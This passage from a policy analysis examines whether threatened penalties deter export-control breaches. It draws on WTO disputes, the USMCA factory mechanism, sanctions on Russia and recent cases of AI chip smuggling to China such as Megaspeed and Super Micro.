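The threat of retaliation was sometimes enough. On 7 December 2015, WTO arbitrators ruled that Canada and Mexico could together impose more than $1 billion a year in retaliation over American rules on labelling the origin of meat. Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork 11 days later. But Canada had started the case in December 2008, so the United States had kept the rules for most of seven years without facing retaliation. WTO retaliation covers only future trade, which gives a government reason to delay compliance.

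The limit on the amount also lets a rich government accept the retaliation and continue the breach. From 1999 the EU accepted American duties on about $117 million of its exports a year rather than lift its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. The two sides settled a decade later with a larger quota for hormone-free beef, and the ban stayed. In terms of the deterrence condition, the WTO sets *L* by the victim's loss, which may be much less than *G*, the target's gain. That is tolerable for beef, but it would be a poor way to set the penalty for diverting AI chips, because the sender wants to prevent that breach altogether.

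The WTO's dispute procedure has been badly damaged since December 2019, when American refusals to approve new judges left its appeal body unable to hear cases. A government that loses a case can now block the final ruling, and any retaliation that would follow, by appealing to that body, unless both sides have agreed to another form of appeal.

### Penalties for a single factory

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, includes a procedure for penalising individual factories. If the United States believes in good faith that a Mexican factory is denying its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively, it can ask Mexico to investigate within 45 days. The two governments then try to agree on a remedy. If they cannot agree, a panel can decide. The factory could eventually lose its lower tariffs or, after repeated violations, its right to sell to the United States.

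The United States can also delay the final customs bill on the factory's goods from the day it makes the request. The goods can still enter the country, but the importer does not know how much it will owe on them. This puts pressure on the factory before anyone has proved a violation and makes delay less attractive than under WTO rules.

The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao that made pickup trucks. Without the agreement's preference, the trucks would have faced a 25 per cent American tariff, a large potential loss for General Motors. Workers voted out their old union contract that August, elected an independent union in February 2022 and soon won an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

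By the end of 2024 the United States had used the procedure about 30 times. Most completed cases ended with a negotiated remedy, such as a new union vote, back pay or reinstatement of dismissed workers, without a final loss of tariff benefits. Cases continue under the second Trump administration, and USTR (2026) lists two requests in November 2026, about the factories of Polygroup Industrias México and Industrias FG.

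Some cases have also failed. VU Manufacturing, a maker of car interiors in northern Mexico, faced two cases, did not complete the agreed remedy and closed its plant in 2023, so the workers the procedure was meant to protect lost their jobs. The United States lost the first case decided by a panel, in 2024, because the panel found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute, which concerned a mine owned by Grupo México. The number of settlements is an imperfect measure of success because it does not show whether other factories changed their behaviour or whether unions kept their gains.

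Even so, about 30 cases in less than four years is far more than governments usually bring under the labour chapters of trade deals, probably in large part because the penalty is narrow. Acting against one factory costs American buyers little and does not threaten trade with Mexico as a whole, so *q*, the chance of punishment after detection, is higher. The penalty also falls on the owners who benefit from the violation, whereas a national tariff would also hit factories that had complied.

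Some chip agreements could also penalise individual sites, since a government could stop deliveries to one data centre instead of a whole country. A factory that suppresses a union gains mainly through lower wages at that factory, so losing its tariff benefits can outweigh the gain. But if a data centre gives a barred company enough computing power to train an advanced AI model, the model is useful far beyond that site. The operator could also move the forbidden work elsewhere. A penalty on one data centre would then be easy to impose but too small to deter, unless it were extended to every site under the same owner.

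### The EU's partial withdrawal from Cambodia

Limiting a penalty to certain products has different effects from limiting it to certain offenders. The EU lets the poorest countries export everything except arms without tariffs or quotas if they respect basic human and labour rights. In 2017 Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party. The EU opened a formal procedure to withdraw Cambodia's trade preferences in February 2019 and decided a year later to restore tariffs on some clothing and footwear, all travel goods and sugar. Cambodia's exports of these products to the EU were worth around €1 billion a year, about a fifth of its total exports there. The tariffs took effect in August 2020, 18 months after the procedure began.

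The EU could have withdrawn all of the preferences, but it limited the penalty, mainly to protect jobs in a poor country whose clothing industry employed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them women. This made the penalty easier to defend and carry out, but also kept its cost low. At 12 per cent, a typical EU tariff on clothing, the duty on €1 billion of goods would be about €120 million a year, and European buyers would bear part of it.

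Cambodia's government did not reverse course. Before the July 2023 election the authorities disqualified the main remaining opposition party, and the ruling party won 120 of the 125 seats. A full withdrawal of trade preferences might not have worked either, since the EU was asking the government to accept competition that could have removed it from power. Cambodia also had another trading partner in China, with which it signed a free trade agreement two months after the EU tariffs began.

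The penalty fell on exporters and garment workers, but the ruling party made the decisions it was meant to change. At Silao, by contrast, the company that stood to lose its tariff benefits could also help fix the problem. To get the same advantage from a small penalty, a chip supplier would need to know which company, and which of its managers, had allowed the chips to be diverted.

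## Did the threat of lost access reduce diversion to Russia?

After the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia in February 2022, much of the trade that replaced direct exports passed through Turkish banks and Hong Kong traders. Unlike Malaysia and Cambodia, which accepted American conditions in return for lower tariffs, these intermediaries had agreed to nothing. Western governments could threaten them only with the loss of Western goods, markets or dollars. These threats are not snapbacks, because no agreement set them out, but they are the largest recent test of whether fear of losing access reduces diversion.

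### Where the trade went

The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain concentrated enforcement on a shared list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. BIS calls it the Common High Priority List and identifies each type by its international customs code, so researchers can follow the goods through trade statistics. The first tier consists of integrated circuits used in guided weapons. Russia does not make these circuits, and few countries do. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools.

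Before the war, Russia bought more than half of these goods from countries that later imposed sanctions. Their direct sales have almost stopped, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics. China's share rose from between 25 and 30 per cent to about 75 per cent, and trade also grew along other routes:

- Hong Kong replaced the Netherlands as Russia's main source of first-tier chips, though in much smaller amounts. Some are probably Western products that traders re-exported at a markup.
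- Turkey's exports of priority goods to Russia rose from $3 million a month at the start of the invasion to $38 million in December 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Turkey Quietly Blocks Military-Linked Goods Exports* (2024).
- The United Arab Emirates supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's priority imports in 2023, but it publishes no product-level figures, so later trade is hard to trace.
- Central Asia and Belarus became a route for Chinese bearings and machine tools. By late 2024 Chinese machine-tool shipments there had risen by more than 1,500 per cent since January 2022, according to the Atlantic Council.

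### Fewer goods, higher prices and longer routes

Estimates of how far Russia's total supply fell depend on which trade records they use. Russia imported $12.5 billion of priority goods in 2023, only 2 per cent less than in 2021, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*. Exports reported by Russia's trading partners suggest a much larger drop. Sher (2024), in *Behind the Scenes*, estimates it at 45 per cent, and Risinger and colleagues estimate it at more than half for an extended period. The partners' figures almost certainly miss some trade, because a country that fears sanctions has reason to hide it. Russia has stopped publishing detailed figures, and unofficial copies of its customs records have become less complete since 2023.

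A country can spend almost as much on imports as before and still get fewer goods. If prices rose by 25 per cent, for example, and it spent 2 per cent less, it would get about 22 per cent fewer goods.

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs data to estimate the fall for a much wider range of products. It compared imports that a government had banned, such as a particular product from Germany, with imports that nobody had banned, before and after the invasion, allowing for changes in demand for each product and in overall trade with each country. Banned imports fell by 55 per cent relative to the others, while imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150 per cent. Overall, total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27 per cent through 2023, so Russia had made up about half of the loss.

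About two-thirds of the increase in Russia's imports through friendly countries consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Russian customs records reveal this because they list both the country that shipped an item and the country that made it. In data that recorded only the shipper, these goods would look like Chinese or Turkish exports.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, tracked goods by trademark instead, because Chinese factories make many Western-branded goods. Traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-branded industrial and dual-use (civilian and military) goods. Neutral brands replaced another 23 to 40 per cent. This suggests more switching to other makers than Egorov and colleagues found, partly because the two studies classify Western-branded goods made in China differently. Both studies still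 found a substantial shortfall.

Chupilkin and colleagues also found that prices rose about 25 per cent more for Western-branded goods than for similar neutral brands. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) report a 122 per cent price rise for strategic products, and attribute the general increase in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters taking larger margins. But they found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for two-thirds of strategic products.

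By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times as much for priority goods as China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 per cent, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) in a later edition of the tracker. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war. The controls don't account for all of either premium, since Russia already paid China a premium in 2021 and one customs code can cover goods of different quality. Imports can also grow despite a high premium. Russia pays China close to 300 per cent extra for machine tools, the only tier in which its imports have grown.

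Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, argues that the bans hurt Russia through circumvention, which makes imports more expensive, slower to arrive and possibly worse. That is a reasonable way to judge the bans if the aim is to drain a war economy. It is less reassuring if the aim is to deny access to a particular item, because a chip works equally well whatever the buyer paid for it.

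Some exporters also gave up legal trade because they feared future bans. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that when at least one government had banned a product, sales from other sanctioning countries where it was still legal also fell. It estimates that the escalation of sanctions after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over 2022 and 2023, and that two-thirds of the reduction was in trade that governments had not banned. The estimate concerns lawful exporters in the sanctioning countries, who had much more to lose than a trader set up to evade the controls.

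### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which let the US Treasury impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank could lose access to the American financial system even if it had acted "unknowingly", as Akin explains in *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). According to ThePrint, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said banks' compliance departments took the order seriously.

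Turkish banks stopped all transactions with Russia for a month, according to Moneyness (2024). Large Chinese banks began restricting payments, and China's total exports to Russia in March 2024 were nearly 16 per cent lower than a year earlier, as The Moscow Times (2024) reported. Trade in priority goods fell much further.

| Exporter to Russia | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, priority goods | Over $600m in December 2023 | Just over $300m a month by spring 2024 | $377m in July 2024; about $317m a month in early 2025 |
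| Turkey, priority goods | $26.5m a month shortly before the order | $4.5m in July 2024 | $4.1m in August 2024 |
| India, one tier of electronics | $137m in August 2024 | $7m in September 2024 | |

The Chinese figures exaggerate the effect, because December 2023 was a peak and trade might have fallen back anyway. The Turkish figures are better evidence. Most of the drop there happened before Turkey's customs system began blocking these exports in the autumn of 2024. CyNews' *Turkey Restricts Export of Key Military-Related Products to Russia* attributes the drop to banks refusing the payments.

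At first, traders don't seem to have rerouted the goods through Turkey's neighbours on a large scale. Turkey's exports of dual-use goods to Russia and its neighbours combined fell by 40 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. But by October some priority goods were thought to be reaching intermediaries in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, which the Turkish customs block did not cover.

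Adeyemo reportedly wrote to India's banking association in July 2024 to warn its members about sensitive trade with Russia. Exports still rose in August, then collapsed in September. The timing fits a delayed response to the warning, although Risinger and colleagues think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also contributed slightly.

China's overall trade with Russia recovered sooner than its trade in priority goods. Total Chinese exports to Russia reached a record $11.25 billion in September 2024, according to UNN's *China's exports to Russia hit a record amid sanctions*. China sent Russia $1.9 billion of priority goods in the first half of 2025, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*. That is roughly half the December 2023 rate, so the bank threat may have had a lasting effect on the goods it was meant to stop. But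 the recovery was uneven, and exports of equipment for making circuit boards surged in the second half of 2024.

Russia has also found cheaper ways to pay. Typical payment fees fell from 12 per cent in 2024 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Odessa Journal. A newer scheme called China Track charges 1 per cent for imports. It offsets Russian companies' debts to China against Chinese debts to Russia, so only the difference has to pass through a bank. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *China Track* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid secondary sanctions. Another payment network, A7, claims to handle nearly 19 per cent of Russian companies' foreign trade, according to a document from the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

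These systems have not removed the problem. In June 2026 an executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said intermediary banks still often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (*Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Surprisingly, Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the prices Russia paid China after the December 2023 order. The total cost may still have risen, because fees paid to separate payment agents might not appear in the customs value of the goods.

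### Listing traders one at a time

By May 2024 the United States had put more than 100 Chinese companies and other entities on its sanctions and export blacklists since the invasion, according to Sher. A blacklisted trader loses its lawful access to American goods, but its owners can register another company and its Russian customer can buy from another seller.

The customs data suggest that new trading relationships formed easily. Chupilkin and colleagues found that almost a quarter of Russia's sanctioned Western-branded imports came through combinations of product, trademark and exporting country that had not appeared before the sanctions. The market for importing Western-branded goods also became less concentrated. Neither result shows what happened to a particular trader after its listing, because new routes would have opened even without any listings. Country-level statistics don't show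 this either, because Hong Kong's total stays the same if one company there stops selling and another takes over its sales.

Listings may still have slowed the trade by forcing buyers to keep finding new suppliers. *Dropping the Baton*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, credits regular and frequent new measures with reducing the flow of critical technology and raising Russia's costs. The minority was criticising the Trump administration for easing off, so it had a political reason to stress the value of regular updates. But the argument is plausible, because a blacklist becomes less useful as new companies replace the ones on it.

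### Why banks responded more than traders

The deterrence condition explains much of the difference. Suppose a bank would earn $1 million in fees on $100 million of Russian payments, but would lose $500 million if it were cut off from dollars. It should refuse the payments if it sees more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being cut off. A trader might make $20 million from the same goods and need only $50,000 to set up a replacement company, so even a certain listing would not deter it. These figures are invented, but real banks do earn a small share of each payment and cannot easily reopen under another name.

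Companies outside finance behaved in a similar way. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of supply chains in neutral countries, found that firms complied more if they exported more to the sanctioning countries, which suggests that firms respond more to the threat when they have more sales to lose. Domestic firms in the neutral countries still increased their exports of sanctioned goods overall.

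The same reasoning explains why some banks kept working with Russia. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes regional banks that process payments for sanctioned oil through layers of intermediaries and shell companies. A small bank with little dollar business has less to lose than a national one. The first Chinese banks the EU listed, in July 2025, were two rural commercial banks, Heihe and Suifenhe, according to Tu, Zhou and Patuelli (2026).

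Threatening banks also stops legitimate trade. A bank that may be punished for a payment it did not understand has reason to turn away every Russian customer, and Turkish banks stopped opening accounts for Russians.

### The EU's contract clause and country ban

Since March 2024, Article 12g of the EU's sanctions regulation has required exporters of priority goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most non-EU countries. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. The contract must provide adequate remedies for a breach, and the exporter must report any breach it discovers to its national authority. A contract that ends supply after a breach works like a small private snapback, but the exporter has to detect the breach and act against its own customer. The clause took effect three months after the American bank order, so researchers cannot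 use national trade figures to separate the effects of the two.

In June 2023 the EU also gave itself the power to restrict exports to an entire country that failed to prevent diversion. It first used this power on 23 April 2026, when it banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and certain telecoms equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) cites Kyrgyzstan's "systematic and persistent failure" to stop these goods from reaching Russia. Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package* (2026) reports that vetoes by Hungary and Slovakia had delayed the whole package since February.

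A country ban covers replacement traders, so a new company in Bishkek cannot legally buy the machines. But a buyer can try a neighbouring country, and Kyrgyzstan was never Russia's main supplier. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that large volumes of the sanctioning countries' exports were reaching Russia through its customs union, which includes Kyrgyzstan.

China matters far more, but European governments are reluctant to impose major sanctions on it because they fear retaliation, according to The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia's Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026). Because the EU waited so long to use its power, and then used it on a small economy, larger countries probably had little reason to fear being next. The power may still have influenced some governments before April 2026. OSW's *A game of cat and mouse* reports that governments that had not joined the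 sanctions typically acted against suspicious trade only under outside pressure.

### What carries over to data-centre chips

Russia found it hardest to replace first-tier chips, which few countries make, whereas Chinese factories could supply machine tools at a high price. The most advanced AI chips also come from very few suppliers, so a buyer that loses access has few good alternatives. Like a bank and unlike a trading company, a data-centre operator cannot move its buildings, loans and customers to a new company for a small registration fee. Threatening the operator or its lenders should therefore work better than listing the intermediaries that buy its servers.

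But banks may be less willing to refuse payments for AI chips. Russia took only 2.7 per cent of China's exports in 2025, so a large Chinese bank could drop Russian customers to protect its dollar business. Many of the companies that American chip controls target are Chinese technology companies, which a Chinese bank would find much harder to turn away.

An interruption of a few months can reduce Russia's production of missiles and drones because these weapons use up components, whereas a diverted AI chip can keep running for years. Russian buyers also needed physical parts, while an AI developer can rent computing power from another country. That rental doesn't go through customs, and the bank sees only a payment for cloud services.

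## Has the threat of lost access reduced AI chip smuggling?

Researchers can use customs records to track sanctioned goods into Russia. These records are much less useful for tracking smuggled AI chips, because smugglers mislabel their shipments, sometimes as tea or toys. Researchers instead estimate the amount of smuggling from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, adding an allowance for those they missed.

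### How many chips have reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, modelled two smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). On one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on to China. On the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company in a third country, order chips in bulk and re-export part of the order. CNAS did not know how many such companies existed or how much they ordered, so it ran a simulation with random values from plausible ranges. The median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, but the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models.

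*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, extends the estimate to the end of 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch combined two estimates. The first, about 530,000 H100-equivalents, adds up alleged diversions and adjusts for false reports and undiscovered cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The combined median is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

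| Period | Chips smuggled (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3m) |
| Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.1m) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6m) |

On these figures, smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024 but three times as much computing power, because they switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

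Epoch's 2024 figure is close to CNAS's, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch based its black-market estimate on the CNAS model. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Epoch also assumed that a median of 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics provide rough evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such figures can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling, because exporters have to hide the shipments from Malaysian customs, while selling the chips in China is legal.

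### Renting chips outside China

Epoch's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. Most of the industry thought such rentals were lawful before November 2026 because, as National Law Review explains, the October 2023 rule did not expressly cover them.

As late as 31 May 2026, BIS was still lenient towards the chip trade. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had until further notice.

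A company that can legally rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle one into China. Rental may therefore have reduced smuggling, in which case fear of punishment does not explain all of the restraint before November 2026.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. American investigators suspect that it also helped send chips to China, which it denies. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's analysis of trade records, cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

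In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Trade and company records fill in the rest:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Megaspeed signs a service agreement with Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore |
| June 2024 | Apex prepays up to $474 million, and Megaspeed starts importing Nvidia servers |
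| 2024 | Commerce opens its investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed; Nvidia puts it on a "no sell" list |
| Late 2025 | BIS pauses its work at the Justice Department's request |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips |
| 19 November 2026 | Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries start to need a licence |
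| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed, five affiliates and Apex to the Entity List |

The investigation began after the imports did, so BIS took about 23 to 29 months to go from suspicion to an Entity List listing, including 17 months after the inspection. It had banned ZTE 72 days after first asking about staff bonuses, but by then it had an admission from ZTE and a suspended order ready to activate. With Megaspeed, BIS had to make a new decision, though it didn't have to prove a breach. It listed Apex because of a "significant risk" that the company was, or could become, involved in smuggling.

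On paper, Nvidia cut Megaspeed off much sooner, in the same month as the inspection. Yet Megaspeed imported about $787 million worth of GB300s that November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, another Bloomberg report. The shipments contained about half as many chips as the US government approved for G42 that month, and Megaspeed didn't need a licence at the time. Nvidia told Bloomberg that November that it had asked the government whether it had to stop dealing with Megaspeed and was told no. The chips may have come through server makers or from earlier orders, but the "no sell" list evidently did not stop deliveries.

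By the time of the listing, Megaspeed could lose only future chips, spare parts and software updates. The new licence requirement had restricted its chip purchases four days earlier. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips, most of which come from Taiwan, because BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will now presumptively refuse Megaspeed a licence. That seems right, but the listing still adds little after two years of investigation.

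Part of the delay occurred while officials decided who should run the case. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia's general counsel called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask about the Megaspeed investigation. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to route any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, which they did not have to do for any other chipmaker. BIS told Bloomberg that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia said it talks to officials to answer questions and provide information. The New York Times did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the pause, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. Prosecutors may also have had their own reasons for the pause, since a public penalty warns a suspect.

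It remains unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Nvidia reported to BIS that it had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than trade records suggested. Nvidia later said it had found the missing equipment in other warehouses but would not say how many chips were there. Epoch includes all 50,000 in its list of allegations, though its model allows for none having reached China.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says Singapore closed its own investigation in 2026 without acting against it. The US government had announced no charges against the company when it published the timeline. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reported after the listing that Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed.

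The listing was also the first since October 2025. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had decided against blacklisting the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. Any buyer that knew of this decision had reason to lower its estimate of *q*, the chance that suspension follows detection.

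### The Super Micro charges

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, including its co-founder. The prosecutors alleged a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the total did.

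*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the group allegedly tried to deceive inspectors by setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines it had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If inspectors only count machines and read labels, more visits may do little to raise *p*, the chance of detecting a breach.

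In this case, BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the suspected front company long before the indictment became public. So BIS can stop deliveries while an investigation continues, as it could have done with Megaspeed, but a secret hold can't deter other buyers.

### The risk to a smuggler

BIS has few resources for finding diverted chips. When CNAS reported in June 2025, the agency's budget was $191 million, and about $55 million of that went to enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three cases described in the press. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave a gap, and they describe the agency's technology as outdated.

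Two brokers in Epoch's records each made about $50 million before expenses, which gives a rough idea of what a smuggler can earn. One bought chips for about $50 million and resold them for $103 million, and the other bought for $180 million and resold for $230 million. If the authorities caught one scheme in four and always punished it, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter either broker. CNAS thinks several of the 2024 cases could each have led to a larger penalty.

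The legal penalties may therefore be severe enough, but a shell company can't pay a $200 million fine. Prison is a stronger threat to people within reach of American police. In October 2025 the owner of Hao Global, a Houston company, pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but brokers who stay in China face little risk of arrest.

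The Commerce Department also says export-control fines have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of goods, so a few large settlements unrelated to AI chips could account for much of the increase.

Punishment also tends to arrive late. The Hao Global pleas came five months after the last shipments, but in a Los Angeles case the alleged exports ran for nearly three years before prosecutors brought charges in August 2025. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years later.

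### Who changed their conduct

Large companies reacted to the November 2026 rule within days. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre and suspended talks on other deals. Samsung and TSMC, which make chips that Chinese companies design, held back some shipments while waiting for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors that the restrictions could slow Chinese AI development in the short term.

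These companies gave up business they had probably considered lawful. Their reaction shows that the United States can quickly stop open trade by well-known companies, as it did with Turkish banks and Russian payments. It is weak evidence of how people who were already hiding their trade would respond.

Some server makers were checking buyers more closely before the recent prosecutions. In October 2023 a supposed Thai buyer ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian company and certified that the servers were not going to China. The buyer had paid more than $20 million by January 2024, when the server maker noticed that one of the people involved had a company in China. The maker also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on the emails, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026). Prosecutors charged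 three people in March 2026.

Malaysia has tightened its rules in stages under American pressure. In March 2025, after Singapore charged three men over a suspected $390 million server fraud, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips. The day after the Megaspeed listing, it said it would advise data centres not to host or serve the seven listed companies, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Customs officers are also checking whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips.

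Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centres, told The Straits Times that capital had become "more selective" but had not left.

Malaysia needs information as well as the will to act, and in late November its trade ministry still had no details of its data centres' Chinese customers. The ministry plans to make operators disclose chips covered by US controls, but the government does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Even then, a landlord that provides only space, power and cooling may not know who is using its tenants' machines.

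### Less smuggling or different routes?

Smuggling seems to have grown in 2025 despite the arrests in Singapore that February and Malaysia's promises in March. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China between April and July. But the reward for smuggling was also rising. In April the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and demand for smuggled chips increased. Smuggling might have grown even faster without the threats and arrests.

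No good evidence shows that smugglers moved from one country to another. Smugglers in the known cases used Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand during overlapping periods, and investigators may have looked harder in those places. The November 2026 rule covers five countries, so switching between neighbours should be harder than it was for traders avoiding the EU's ban on Kyrgyzstan. But the rule also restricts the rental that had given Chinese companies an alternative to smuggling. If they respond as buyers did to the H20 restriction, smuggling could increase.

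Prices would help show whether deterrence is working. If smuggling becomes riskier, banned chips should get more expensive in China relative to other countries, and fewer should arrive. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests the controls had not yet made them very scarce. A fall in price alone would be ambiguous, since it could also mean buyers had lost interest.

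Each month, researchers could also compare China's recorded server imports from each neighbour with that neighbour's recorded exports to China. Adding up the gaps for all the neighbours would show whether a drop in smuggling through Malaysia was a real reduction or a change of route. Random inspections that check whether the machines work would replace Epoch's assumed detection rate with a measured one.

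### Do strict controls help Chinese suppliers?

Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD have lobbied for freedom to sell to China, arguing that this would help American national security. A common argument for such sales is that Chinese companies cut off from American chips will buy from domestic suppliers, which can then spend the revenue on catching up. Huawei's recovery gives this some support, as does Alibaba's expectation that its own chips will reduce the long-term effects of the remote-access rule.

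The smuggling suggests that Chinese suppliers had not caught up by 2025. Buyers who pay black-market prices for Nvidia chips presumably cannot get Chinese chips that are good enough, or cannot get enough of them. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend processors in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the supply as prone to defects and spread thinly among developers. Chinese companies could also have their chip designs made in foreign factories, but the November 2026 rule restricts that too.

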